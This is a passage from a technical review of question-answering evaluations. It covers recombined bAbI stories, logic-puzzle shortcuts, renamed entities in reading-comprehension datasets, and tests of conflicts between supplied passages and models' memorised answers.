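The three networks score nearly the same on the original tasks. On the recombined stories, the first network to pass all of bAbI answers fewer than a third of the questions correctly, and pretraining raises accuracy by about 30 to 40 percentage points.

Part of the drop comes from longer chains of reasoning, since questions in the recombined 12-task test depend on an average of 3.7 supporting facts. Tamari and colleagues checked that the new patterns were not too hard for the networks to learn. They also found that the original tasks give a network no reason to learn that if Mary gives John the milk, the two must be in the same place. Two of those tasks include giving, but neither asks where the people are.

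Adding the missing location questions to the original stories tripled the training data for the seven-task version, from 63,000 to about 190,000 examples, but raised T5's score only to 71.6%. Training on just 17,000 stories that were more varied raised it to 95.8%. On the 12-task version, T5 scored 84.8% after training on varied stories, with 99% on questions that needed one supporting fact and 81% on those that needed three or more. The test still contained combinations that the varied stories had left out, and T5 often scored below 70% on the more complex of these.

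T5's remaining errors were inconsistent across question types. It did well when asked where a person was, but much worse when asked whether that person was in a given room, though both questions require the same information. On one kind of yes-or-no question about uncertain locations, its accuracy was close to zero, well below chance. A model that kept a single record of where everyone was would not show this pattern.

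Scores on the recombined stories also predicted performance on ordinary text better than scores on the original bAbI tasks did. Tamari and colleagues compared 20 networks' scores on synthetic stories with their scores on SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The correlation was 0.92 for the recombined seven-task stories. For the original bAbI tasks it was between −0.4 and 0.08, so a high bAbI score did not predict how well a network would read a real passage.

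### Rules that ignore names altogether

Renaming cannot remove a shortcut that doesn't use names. Zhang, Li and colleagues found such a shortcut in SimpleLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022). Each puzzle consists of some facts, such as "Alice is smart", some rules, such as "If smart, evil", and a question about whether another statement about Alice follows. The adjectives come at random from a list of 150 and their meanings don't affect the answer, which amounts to renaming everything in every puzzle.

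Zhang and colleagues used BERT and first proved that it was large enough to solve the puzzles. They set its weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of inference, and this version solved every puzzle of up to ten steps. They then trained ordinary BERT models on puzzles of up to six steps, generated in two ways. The rules-first method generates random facts and rules and then computes the answer. The answers-first method picks at random which adjectives are true of Alice and then generates facts and rules consistent with those answers. Either method can produce any puzzle in the set, but some kinds of puzzle are more common with one method than with the other.

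| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Answers-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers-first | Answers-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both kinds together did not solve the problem. That model scored 95.6% on six-step puzzles of the kinds it had trained on, but 55.2% when a small change to the answers-first method gave the statements more alternative proofs.

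BERT used the number of rules in a puzzle as one of its patterns. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a puzzle with many rules is more likely to have the answer "true". The answer was "true" for 49.9% of rules-first puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues removed this link by discarding examples until "true" and "false" were about equally common at each number of rules up to 80. On six-step puzzles, the accuracy of the model trained on the unbalanced set fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when it was tested on the balanced set. A new model trained on balanced puzzles did better on answers-first puzzles, scoring 68.1% instead of 57.3% at six steps.

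Removing every such pattern is impractical. The number of facts and the average length of the rules also help predict the answer, and combinations of features predict it better. For one combination of three such features, 99.1% of the answers were "true". Balancing that case alone would require generating at least 55 times as many puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. Their results show that it had not learned the correct general procedure, which would work equally well on both kinds of puzzle. But the rules-first model still scored 96.0% on answers-first puzzles with three steps, and it is very unlikely to have done that by counting rules. It may have learned a partly correct method for short chains and relied more on statistical patterns as the chains grew longer.

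### Family stories with placeholder names

In the logic puzzles, every sentence follows a template. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) combined anonymous characters with more natural language. Its stories describe family members, and the network has to infer a relationship the story does not state. In one example, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and phones his brother Boyd, who then takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The relationship to infer is that Brett is Jim's grandfather.

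A program generated the family trees and chose the facts. Paid workers then wrote 6,016 short passages expressing those facts. The program drew the names at random, and the researchers replaced them with placeholders before training. They kept 20% of the passages and 10% of the possible chains of relationships out of the training data. Since the answer is a relationship, a network never has to output a name.

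On stories with two or three relevant facts, the networks that read the text scored between 37% and 67%. A graph network, which received the relationships as a diagram of linked people, scored 100%. When the researchers let the training and test stories share passages, the text networks became competitive with the graph network, even though some chains of relationships were still new. The text networks' main difficulty was therefore extracting facts from unfamiliar wording, which hiding the names had neither revealed nor removed.

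The graph network had a different weakness, despite its perfect score. Suppose the story about Brett also mentions that his wife, Anna, is Boyd's mother. This is true and harmless, but it adds a second route from Brett to Boyd, which creates a loop in the diagram. After training on stories without such extra facts, the graph network scored only 24% on stories that had them. After training on stories that included them, it scored 98%. It had learned a method that depended on the shape of the diagram, so changing the names could not have revealed the weakness.

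Some of the text networks scored higher when Sinha and colleagues added irrelevant facts, with one rising from 53% to 76%. They suggest that the extra sentences revealed details such as a character's gender, which would help a network choose between "grandson" and "granddaughter" without following the whole chain. If so, the added facts made a shortcut more effective, and the higher scores are not evidence of better reasoning.

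These results come from networks trained on CLUTRR. *PBEBench* (2025) instead gave the stories to recent open models with no CLUTRR training. Models trained to write out their reasoning generally did better, though the gap was fairly small. The two gpt-oss models among them did best at medium reasoning effort. At higher settings they more often failed to finish their reasoning and gave no answer, a failure unrelated to names or shortcuts.

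### What each kind of test can catch

The table gives examples of simple rules that each change to a test would expose or could miss.

| Change to the test | A rule it would expose | A rule it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange people's names between tasks | Link "she" to Sandra or Mary, but not to Julie | Give the last place mentioned |
| Combine known events in new ways | An object is always with whoever picked it up | Treat Sandra differently from Julie |
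| Generate puzzles by another method | Answer "true" if there are many rules | Any pattern that both methods produce equally |
| Use new wording for the same facts | Recognise a relationship only in a memorised sentence | Assume that family diagrams have no loops |

Researchers ran two of these tests on the Self-Attentive Associative Memory network. It answered about 96% of questions correctly when names were exchanged, but only about 36% in the 12-task version of the test that put known events in new combinations. The two studies trained the network differently and used slightly different sets of tasks, but a 60-point gap is too large for those differences to explain. A tester who had only exchanged the names would have concluded that the network could handle almost any bAbI story.

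## Renaming people and places in real passages, from 2021

Pretrained models such as BERT let researchers test new names without the output problem of the early memory networks. Most systems built on these models answered by marking a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage. The model turns each word piece i into a vector hᵢ and scores it as a possible start and a possible end of the answer:

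P(start at i) = softmax(a · hᵢ)

P(end at i) = softmax(b · hᵢ)

Fine-tuning produces a vector a for starts and a vector b for ends, and the model applies them to every word, whether or not it occurred in training. But hᵢ combines information about the word itself and the words around it, so researchers could now ask how far the model still relied on the name.

### How the 2021 study renamed its answers

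Yan and colleagues renamed the answers to questions in five existing datasets. Suppose a question asks who wrote a certain thriller, and the passage names Jack Higgins. Their software takes four steps:

1. It finds the names in the passage and keeps the question only if the answer contains a person, an organisation or a place (a country, state or city).
2. It divides the name into replaceable parts, here a male first name and a surname.
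3. It draws a new name of the same kind for each part.
4. It replaces each part wherever it occurs in the passage, the question and the expected answer.

All other names stayed the same. The new names were other answers from the same test set, random strings, or real names from databases (official US records for people and a worldwide list for places). The researchers averaged the scores over five draws of new names and counted an answer as right only if the marked span matched exactly.

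The third step replaces a man's first name with another man's name, so a later "he" still fits. The procedure does not preserve nationality, however, so a French minister could receive a common American name. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a more recent substitution dataset, draws from a bank of 76,953 entities sorted by broad type, such as person or organisation. These types do not separate names by gender, so a woman's name could replace a man's.

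The fourth step can miss a mention, which leaves one person with two names. Yan and colleagues checked 30 TriviaQA questions for each type of entity. The software found every mention in 86.7% of the questions about people and 96.7% of those about organisations and places.

### Five datasets and two ways of making them

BERT lost accuracy on all five datasets, but the losses differed enormously.

| Dataset | Original names | Names from the same test set | Names from databases | Random strings |
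|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2% | 78.7% | 78.8% | 76.9% |
| Natural Questions | 64.4% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| HotpotQA | 60.0% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 49.5% |
| SearchQA | 69.5% | 53.6% | 50.2% | 23.6% |
| TriviaQA | 73.4% | 59.0% | 50.4% | 25.4% |

For the first three datasets, paid workers marked the answer in a passage. SearchQA and TriviaQA use distant supervision, a cheaper method in which web text paired with a question counts as supporting the answer if it contains the answer's words. A page that lists Jack Higgins among other authors would count even if it never mentioned the thriller.

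Yan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such pairs has little chance to learn to read, because the evidence is often missing. It may instead learn that Higgins is a British author, or learn to mark "Jack Higgins" whenever a question asks for an author. This explanation is plausible, but comparing the five datasets cannot prove it because they also differ in other ways.

The test questions have the same defect as the training questions. If a passage contains no information about who wrote the thriller, even a perfect reader could not answer after the renaming. Some of the loss on SearchQA and TriviaQA therefore comes from questions that can be answered only with outside knowledge.

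Most errors came from marking the wrong entity. On SearchQA, BERT marked something unrelated to the answer in about 14% of questions with the original names and 65% with random strings. Random strings also made it harder to mark where a name began and ended. Among the questions where BERT marked at least part of the right name, the share with a wrong boundary rose from about 19% to 33%, but these boundary errors account for much less of the drop in correct answers.

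Renaming places lowered accuracy the most. With names from databases, BERT's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 36.3 points for places, 19.0 for people and 16.8 for organisations. The software missed fewer mentions of places than of people, so missed mentions cannot explain this order. Yan and colleagues point to the training data, which had about 12,000 distinct place names, compared with 54,000 names of people and 40,000 of organisations.

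A separate check supports them. They trained a model to recognise names in SQuAD passages and tested it on renamed answers. With database names, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 43.2% on places, but only from 75.6% to 58.0% on people. A question-answering model that does not recognise an unfamiliar word as a city is unlikely to choose it when the answer should be a city.

### Why SpanBERT held up better

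RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but was pretrained for longer on more text. SpanBERT differs mainly in its pretraining task. All three models learn in pretraining to fill in hidden parts of a text. These are individual word pieces for BERT and RoBERTa, and runs of neighbouring pieces for SpanBERT, which also learns to predict each run from the pieces on either side of it.

| Names | RoBERTa, SearchQA | SpanBERT, SearchQA | RoBERTa, TriviaQA | SpanBERT, TriviaQA |
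|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.1% | 73.2% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| Same test set | 60.7% | 60.3% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Databases | 54.0% | 57.9% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| Random strings | 21.0% | 41.5% | 35.6% | 51.9% |

The replacement names in the second row came from the same test set, so they were familiar. Only 2% of the word pieces in TriviaQA's set never occurred in a name in the training passages. Both models still lost about 11 points on TriviaQA and 13 on SearchQA. Unfamiliar spelling explains very little of the drop, so the models had probably been using what they knew about the original person or place.

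SpanBERT's advantage appears only when the names become less familiar. Between the second row and the last, RoBERTa lost another 32 points on TriviaQA, while SpanBERT lost 16. One likely reason is that SpanBERT was trained to predict whole spans from the surrounding text. More pretraining text is an unlikely explanation, since SpanBERT used the same books and Wikipedia articles as BERT, and less text than RoBERTa.

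Using a larger model did not help in the same way. The large version of RoBERTa scored 82.3% on TriviaQA, 3.7 points above the smaller one, but its score dropped slightly more when names from a database replaced the originals (19.7 points, compared with 18.1).

Yan and colleagues then tried to increase SpanBERT's advantage. Before fine-tuning, they continued its pretraining for 8,000 steps on the same text and compared four ways of choosing which words to hide. In the entity-based version, the model had to restore a complete name half the time and a random span the other half.

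Entity-based masking raised accuracy on SearchQA with database names from 57.9% to 59.3%, and on TriviaQA with random strings from 51.9% to 55.5%. On SQuAD, where there was little lost accuracy to recover, the score fell by a fraction of a point. Some of the gains were within the variation between training runs. Continuing with BERT's ordinary masking lowered accuracy with random strings, from 41.5% to 34.8% on SearchQA, so extra training alone does not explain the gains. The best result on TriviaQA with random strings was still more than 20 points below SpanBERT's score with the original names.

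Changing the fine-tuning data is a more obvious remedy, and An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried it on multiple-choice questions about social situations. They made a training set 16 times larger in which names from different groups appeared equally often. After training on it, BERT still made different kinds of mistakes for different groups of names. They concluded that the differences came mainly from pretraining, the stage that entity-based masking changes.

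### African names in SQuAD passages

Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, tested how well models handle names from a region underrepresented in the training data. They found that about 90% of the most frequent cities and countries in SQuAD 2.0 were in Europe or the Americas. Their method, EntSwap, replaces people, organisations, cities, countries, nationalities and other locations with African ones from Wikidata, a public database. It changes every name it detects, not only the answer. The resulting test set is AfriSQuAD2.

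| Model | Base, original | Base, African names | Large, original | Large, African names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.57% | 74.42% | 80.83% | 79.29% |
| RoBERTa | 80.35% | 78.05% | 85.08% | 81.60% |
| DeBERTa | 83.84% | 80.32% | 88.07% | 84.14% |

In Siro and Ajayi's tests, each large model lost more points than its smaller version when African names replaced the original ones, but it still scored higher with African names than the smaller version did with the original ones. These results differ from Siro and Ajayi's claim that large models are less affected.

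The overall drops also hide a much larger drop on answerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage cannot answer, which the model should decline. BERT-large fell from 79.41% to 71.50% on the answerable questions and rose from 82.25% to 87.06% on the unanswerable ones. The rise probably came from declining more often, which automatically raises the score on unanswerable questions, rather than from getting better at spotting them. In a sample of 100 questions, BERT declined to answer 40% of those that had an answer.

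Some of those refusals may have been correct. Siro and Ajayi found that EntSwap replaced people's names correctly about 89% of the time. If a question keeps an old name that no longer appears in the passage, "no answer" is the right response. The method can also break a connection between names. In their example, the Normans, who gave their name to Normandy in France, become the Aremu, who gave theirs to Nairobi in Nigeria. The new names don't resemble each other, and Nairobi is in Kenya, not Nigeria.

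The paper's abstract singles out people's names as especially challenging. In the error analysis, names of entirely African origin accounted for most of the lost answers about people. But when Siro and Ajayi left one type of entity unchanged and renamed the rest, keeping organisations helped BERT-large most:

| Entities left unchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.29% |
| Organisations | 80.61% |
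| Locations | 80.17% |
| People | 80.08% |
| Nationalities | 79.68% |
| Countries | 79.57% |
| Cities | 78.54% |

Even this ranking is uncertain, and the results do not establish that people's names are harder than other names. The differences are small, and keeping the original cities made the score worse. People's names were also the most common type in the test set, so renaming them changed more of the text.

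### Rare names, common names and word pieces

Unfamiliar names usually split into more pieces than familiar ones, and the splitting itself could cause a model's errors. An and Rudinger separated this effect from those of race and gender. They recorded which wrong answers misled BERT when each of 686 first names appeared in a question. Among names associated with the same race and gender, whether a name was one piece or several could almost always be identified from these patterns. Among names with the same number of pieces, race or gender could usually be identified too. Both the number of pieces and the race or gender associated with a name therefore affect which mistakes a model makes, but the experiment did not measure whether they reduce accuracy.

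Splitting is only a partial explanation. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether models link a name in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, to the same name in Latin letters. Names split into more pieces were harder to link, but a model still matched 36 of 159 names that had 11 or 12 pieces. Automatic conversion to Latin letters reduced the number of pieces but did not reliably help, while using the spelling that people actually use did. Linking the names seems to have required a spelling familiar to the models, not just one with fewer pieces.

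Common names are not always easy for models either. Yan and colleagues found that SpanBERT scored almost the same on TriviaQA with popular US first names (73.0%) as with unpopular ones (72.7%). But Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found that names of famous people could affect a model's answers. They put pairs of names into 26 question templates and then swapped the names. This changed RoBERTa-large's choice in 9.8% of cases overall and in 34.6% of those involving "Hillary".

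The names' national origin mattered more than popularity in the 2021 study. On TriviaQA, BERT scored 54.6% with US names, 48.8% with Arabic names and 44.8% with Chinese names, all in Latin letters. For SpanBERT, the gap between US and Chinese names was only 3.9 points.

### Renaming tests on newer models

BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT are now old models, so the exact size of their losses is a poor guide to how current models behave. Later studies repeat parts of the experiment on newer models. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, put Arab and Western names into the same passages and asked Llama-3.3-70B to extract them. It found 98.6% of Arab places and 99.9% of Western ones in English, compared with 80.7% and 95.6% in Arabic.

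Several models did worst on names that were either very rare or extremely frequent in web text. Many frequent Arabic names are also ordinary words, such as "Makloube", which is both a dish and an adjective meaning "flipped". Arab names that formed a single piece were harder for the models, the opposite of what the splitting explanation predicts.

Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, ran a similar test on four open models in English and nine Asian languages. In English, the gaps between Asian and Western names were mostly between 1 and 5 points, and neither group had a consistent advantage, so newer models handle a change of names fairly well in simple English extraction. The gaps were often larger in the Asian languages, reaching almost 19 points in Japanese.

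Renaming can still lower accuracy on harder questions. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, used 508 multiple-choice questions about polite but hostile remarks in a Chinese television drama. They renamed the characters consistently, had two language models check the results, and removed questions that depended on a name. With step-by-step thinking switched off, renaming lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 58.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 67.9% to 58.2% for Qwen3.8-Max. The drama is famous, so the models may have already known the characters. An 8-billion-parameter model that Kang and colleagues had trained on expert readings of other scenes lost no accuracy, even though its training used the original names.

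Renaming can slightly lower a model's score even on a short text that leaves little room for recall. When *MemoReason* (2026) replaced only the names in documents and left the correct answers unchanged, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score fell by 3.8 points. The score of the version trained to reason before answering fell by 1.3 points, which was within the margin of error.

A current model's score can also drop after renaming for reasons other than memorisation. *ALIAS* (2026) renamed the elements of tasks in which models write formal specifications of software. Renaming lowered a Qwen model's correctness by 4.9 points on tasks it had never seen, whose solutions it could not have memorised.

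To rule out word pieces as a cause, testers have to check how each model splits the names. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, ran nearly 500,000 first names through 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces. Only 23,095 names were a single piece in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 were a single piece in all 12. "Emily" can be one piece where "Emilee" is two, so names that look equivalent to a person may not be equivalent for the model.

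## Passages that contradict what the model remembers, from 2021

When a tester replaces the answer throughout a passage with another name, a model that writes its own answer can still give the old one, while a model that marks a span in the passage cannot, because the old answer is no longer there. If a model answers "Germany" after every "Germany" in the passage has been changed to "Taiwan", the old name almost certainly came from parametric memory. Longpre and colleagues built their 2021 test around such cases, which they call knowledge conflicts.

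### Four ways to replace an answer

The software keeps a question if the answer is a person, an organisation, a place, a date or a number. It then replaces every occurrence of that answer in the passage and leaves the rest unchanged. One question is whom you meet at the gates of heaven, and the software replaces Saint Peter's name in a passage that describes him guarding the gates.

| Substitution | How the software chooses the new answer | Example |
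|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Another answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type | the United Nations |
| Popularity | A person with a chosen level of Wikipedia traffic | John Wayne |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter |

Corpus substitution is the main test. Type swaps deliberately produce nonsense. Alias substitutions create no conflict, so they measure how much a harmless change disturbs the model.

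The researchers checked 80 to 100 passages of each kind by hand. After corpus substitution, 84% of the passages were grammatical and the checkers picked out the expected answer in 82%, compared with 98% and 91% for the original passages. A careful human reader would therefore also get some of the altered questions wrong.

The main model was T5, fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs questions typed into Google with Wikipedia passages. Researchers call a model that answers from passages a reader, because a separate search program finds the passages. During fine-tuning, each question came with one retrieved passage, which did not always contain the answer. In the test, the reader received the correct passage, either unchanged or with the answer replaced.

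### The memorization ratio

Among the questions that the reader answered correctly before the swap, let p_o be the share for which it still gives the original answer afterward, and p_s the share for which it gives the substitute. The memorization ratio is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here are invented results for three readers, each tested on 1,000 questions:

| Reader | Original | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio |
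|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 540 | 280 | 25% |
| B | 10 | 30 | 960 | 25% |
| C | 2 | 98 | 900 | 2% |

Readers A and B have the same ratio, although A follows the passage 18 times as often. Reader C has the best ratio of the three and gives the answer in the passage less than 10% of the time. The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither name, so it means little without the share of substitute answers beside it. (A later measure, the shortcut rate, counts old answers as a share of all wrong ones.)

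Answers that matched neither the original nor the substitute were common in the real results too. The T5 reader usually gave the substitute no more than half the time. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of the "neither" answers that followed corpus substitution and found that nearly half did not occur in the passage. In one case, the altered passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", and the reader answered "the oiled bird". Another fifth were variants of the original or substitute answer, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", that the strict scoring wrongly counted as "neither".

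### What made a reader fall back on memory

Overlap with the training questions affected the ratio most. It was 29.5% on questions from the reader's own fine-tuning set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. Most of what the reader recalled therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning, and much less from pretraining.

Longpre and colleagues compared versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and found that larger models recalled more. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose with model size from below 15% to at least 50%.

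The quality of the search program used in fine-tuning also affected the ratio. Readers trained on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often, had higher ratios, while those trained on passages that always contained the answer had very low ones. This makes sense because a reader whose passage lacks the answer can only get the question right from memory, so training rewards it for ignoring the passage. RoBERTa, which answered by marking a span of the passage, hardly ever gave the old answer, but at least 15% of its answers matched neither the old name nor the substitute.

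In the type-swap test, the ratio depended strongly on the type of the original answer. When text replaced a date or number, such as "the United Nations" in place of a year, the ratio was at least 83% on questions with familiar answers. When the original answer was a name, the reader more often gave the substitute, even though it was of the wrong type. The reader also gave a substitute person's name more often when that person had more Wikipedia traffic.

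The reader was less confident on the altered passage than on the original in about 74% of cases from familiar data. A system could use that drop in confidence to decline such questions, but the researchers point out that it would then give no answer even though the passage contains one.

### Readers trained on many passages

Most search-based systems of the time read more than one passage. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) repeated the test in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* with Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader built on T5 that can combine 100 retrieved passages. They replaced the answer in every passage that contained it. The second column of the table gives the share of questions for which the search found the answer, and the last four describe the reader's answers after the swap.

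| Passages in training / in the test | Search found the answer | Original | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 48.5% | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| 5 / 5 | 72.9% | 2.7% | 53.1% | 44.2% | 4.8% |
| 50 / 1 | 86.8% | 0.3% | 82.0% | 17.7% | 0.4% |
| 50 / 50 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 50.4% | 48.5% | 2.1% |
| 100 / 100 | 88.7% | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |

These results are for Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, the ratio fell from 34.8% with one passage to 8.5% with 100.

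The third row shows that training was responsible. A reader trained on 50 passages almost never gave the old answer, even when tested with a single passage. This fits the earlier finding about search quality, since a reader given 50 passages in training seldom had to rely on memorized answers.

The fourth row is a real case of a misleading ratio. At 2.1%, it looks much better than the 14.1% in the first row, yet this reader gave the substitute less often, 50.4% of the time instead of 61.1%. (The comparison is rough, because each row covers only the questions that its reader had originally answered correctly.)

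A low ratio is also weak evidence of careful reading. In another test, Chen and colleagues negated the verb but kept the answer, so that "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" became "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". When they negated every sentence containing the answer, the 100-passage reader still gave that answer 71% of the time. It may have been copying any suitable-looking name or date from the passages, which would also lead it to give the substitute after a swap.

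Memory seemed to matter again when the passages disagreed. With the answer replaced in a random half of the relevant passages, the reader gave the original 52% of the time and the substitute 25% on Natural Questions, and 59% and 15% on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that readers use memory to break ties. The oddness of the substitutes probably contributed, since the preference for the original weakened when the alternative answer was more realistic. (Replacing only some of the names in a document also lowered accuracy in *MemoReason*, in most cases by more than replacing them all.)

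### A score for each entity

The memorization ratio gives one number for a whole set of questions, and it counts only which answer the model gave, ignoring how probable the model made it. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores based on the probabilities. Let q be a question about a particular entity and c a text placed before it. Then

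persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln[ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) · persuasion(c, q)

The first sum runs over the possible answers, and p(a | q) is the probability of answer a averaged over all the texts in the test. Persuasion measures how far one text moves the model's probabilities away from that average. Susceptibility is the mean persuasion of all the texts, and is zero if the choice of text doesn't change the probabilities.

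Suppose a tester shows a model one of two sentences, chosen with equal probability, and then asks for the capital of Slovenia. One sentence gives the capital as Oz and the other as Narnia. One model assigns 99% probability to the name it has just read and 1% to the other name. A second model assigns 60% and 40%. The name in the sentence is always the most likely answer for both models, so both have a memorization ratio of zero. Their susceptibility scores are about 0.64 and 0.02, because the sentence almost completely determines the first model's answer, while the second model is close to guessing.

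Du and colleagues found a problem with questions that have a low memorization ratio. The model may not have been able to answer some of them in the first place, and the ratio does not distinguish these from questions on which a text overturned a firm answer.

One study tested Pythia models on 122 kinds of question, such as the capital of a country, with 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. The hypothesis was that texts would influence answers less for real entities, which had appeared in the models' pretraining data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, texts had significantly less influence for real entities in 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions and in 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Texts also tended to have less influence when an entity and its answer had often appeared close together in the training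 data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

Du and colleagues estimated the probabilities from the first word piece of each answer, so their scores can't distinguish two answers that begin with the same piece. The scores also depend on which texts the tester includes.

### When memory is the better source

When a passage says the United Nations guards heaven, it is arguably reasonable for a model to still answer "Saint Peter". Longpre and colleagues accept that there may be good reason to doubt such a passage, and they note that keeping the remembered answer could give some protection against planted false documents. The same argument applies, less strongly, to the passage about Taiwan in the First World War. A high memorization ratio therefore partly reflects a model's ability to recognise false passages.

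In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) object that testers had been using false passages to contradict a model's correct memories, whereas people usually give a model documents to correct its mistaken ones. They therefore collected questions that a model answered wrongly from memory and gave it a real passage with the right answer. For example, a model might answer from memory that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and then be given a passage about him catching cholera.

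Across six datasets, three open models kept their old answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Llama2-7B kept it in 1.6% of cases on average, switched to the right answer in 77.0%, and gave a different wrong answer in 21.3%. The models were more likely to keep the old answer if it also appeared in the passage.

These low figures don't disprove the 2021 results, because Kortukov and colleagues used different models and a different kind of passage, and selected questions that the models answered wrongly from memory. Many of a model's wrong answers may be weakly memorized, which would make them easier to replace than the correct answers in the earlier test.

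The usual reply to the objection is that whether a model should follow the passage or its memory depends on the task. *HalluLens* (2025) describes FaithEval, a set of test questions that includes passages contradicting common sense, and states that a model should answer in line with the passage it was given, even if the answer is factually wrong. Someone who asks what a contract states or what happens in a novel wants an answer based on the text. *HalluLens* also reports that models tested on FaithEval often answered from common knowledge instead of the passage.

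Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the instructions and kept the conflicts the same. They first identified each model's beliefs, then gave it passages that agreed with a belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. When it was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd contradictions, and 33.7% with plausible ones.

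GPT-5.2 used its memory when told not to, and also used the passage when told to ignore it. Good judgement about which passages to trust cannot excuse these errors, because the instructions specified which source to use. Sun and colleagues found that a conflict had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage.

The reply works less well for the reader models of 2021. They had no written instruction to trust the passage, and during fine-tuning they could sometimes answer correctly from memory. Their results show how the models behaved after that training, but are poor evidence about whether the same models could have followed a passage if told to.

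### Conflicts in newer models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five newer models questions, each preceded by a single sentence that stated a wrong answer, for instance that the director of *Breaking Bad* was John Farrow, who died in 1954. In a second version, the model first gave its own answer and then received the false sentence as a new source. Two further versions, run on 100 of the 450 questions, told the model which source to use.

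| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The figures are the share of questions on which the model gave the false answer. The three closed models switched almost completely between the document and their memory when explicitly told which to use. The two open models followed the document just as reliably when told to, but were much worse at ignoring it.

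Many of these questions involved no conflict, because the models could answer only 40% to 62% of them correctly without help. Longpre and colleagues had excluded such questions. But GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.7% of the time even for the best-known third of the subjects, so ignorance does not explain the whole result. Prior knowledge had more effect when the model had already committed to an answer. In that version, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer on 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about well-known ones.

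A one-sentence document is also an easy test because it contains only one answer the model could copy. This may be why GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer every time while GPT-5.2 lost 31 points on Sun and colleagues' absurd passages, though the two studies also used different models and kinds of question.

The effect of a conflict looks small in writing tasks too. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) asked models to turn structured data about Czech and Slovak subjects into text. Some of the data was true, some contradicted real facts, and some was fictional. Kimi K3, chosen as the judge because it agreed well with human ratings, rated the texts based on false data only 0.05 points lower than those based on true data, on a scale from 1 to 5. The difference was three to four times larger when a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge. Sun and colleagues had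 warned that a judging model's own memory can bias its ratings, so some apparent conflicts may come from the judge's memory.

### Training on altered passages

Altered passages can also serve as training data. Longpre and colleagues enlarged their fine-tuning set by about a quarter by adding corpus-substituted passages in which the substitute was the correct answer. A model that relied on memory would get these examples wrong.

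| Test questions | Memorization ratio, before | After | Accuracy on original passages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New, with familiar answers | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| New, with unfamiliar answers | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| From NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

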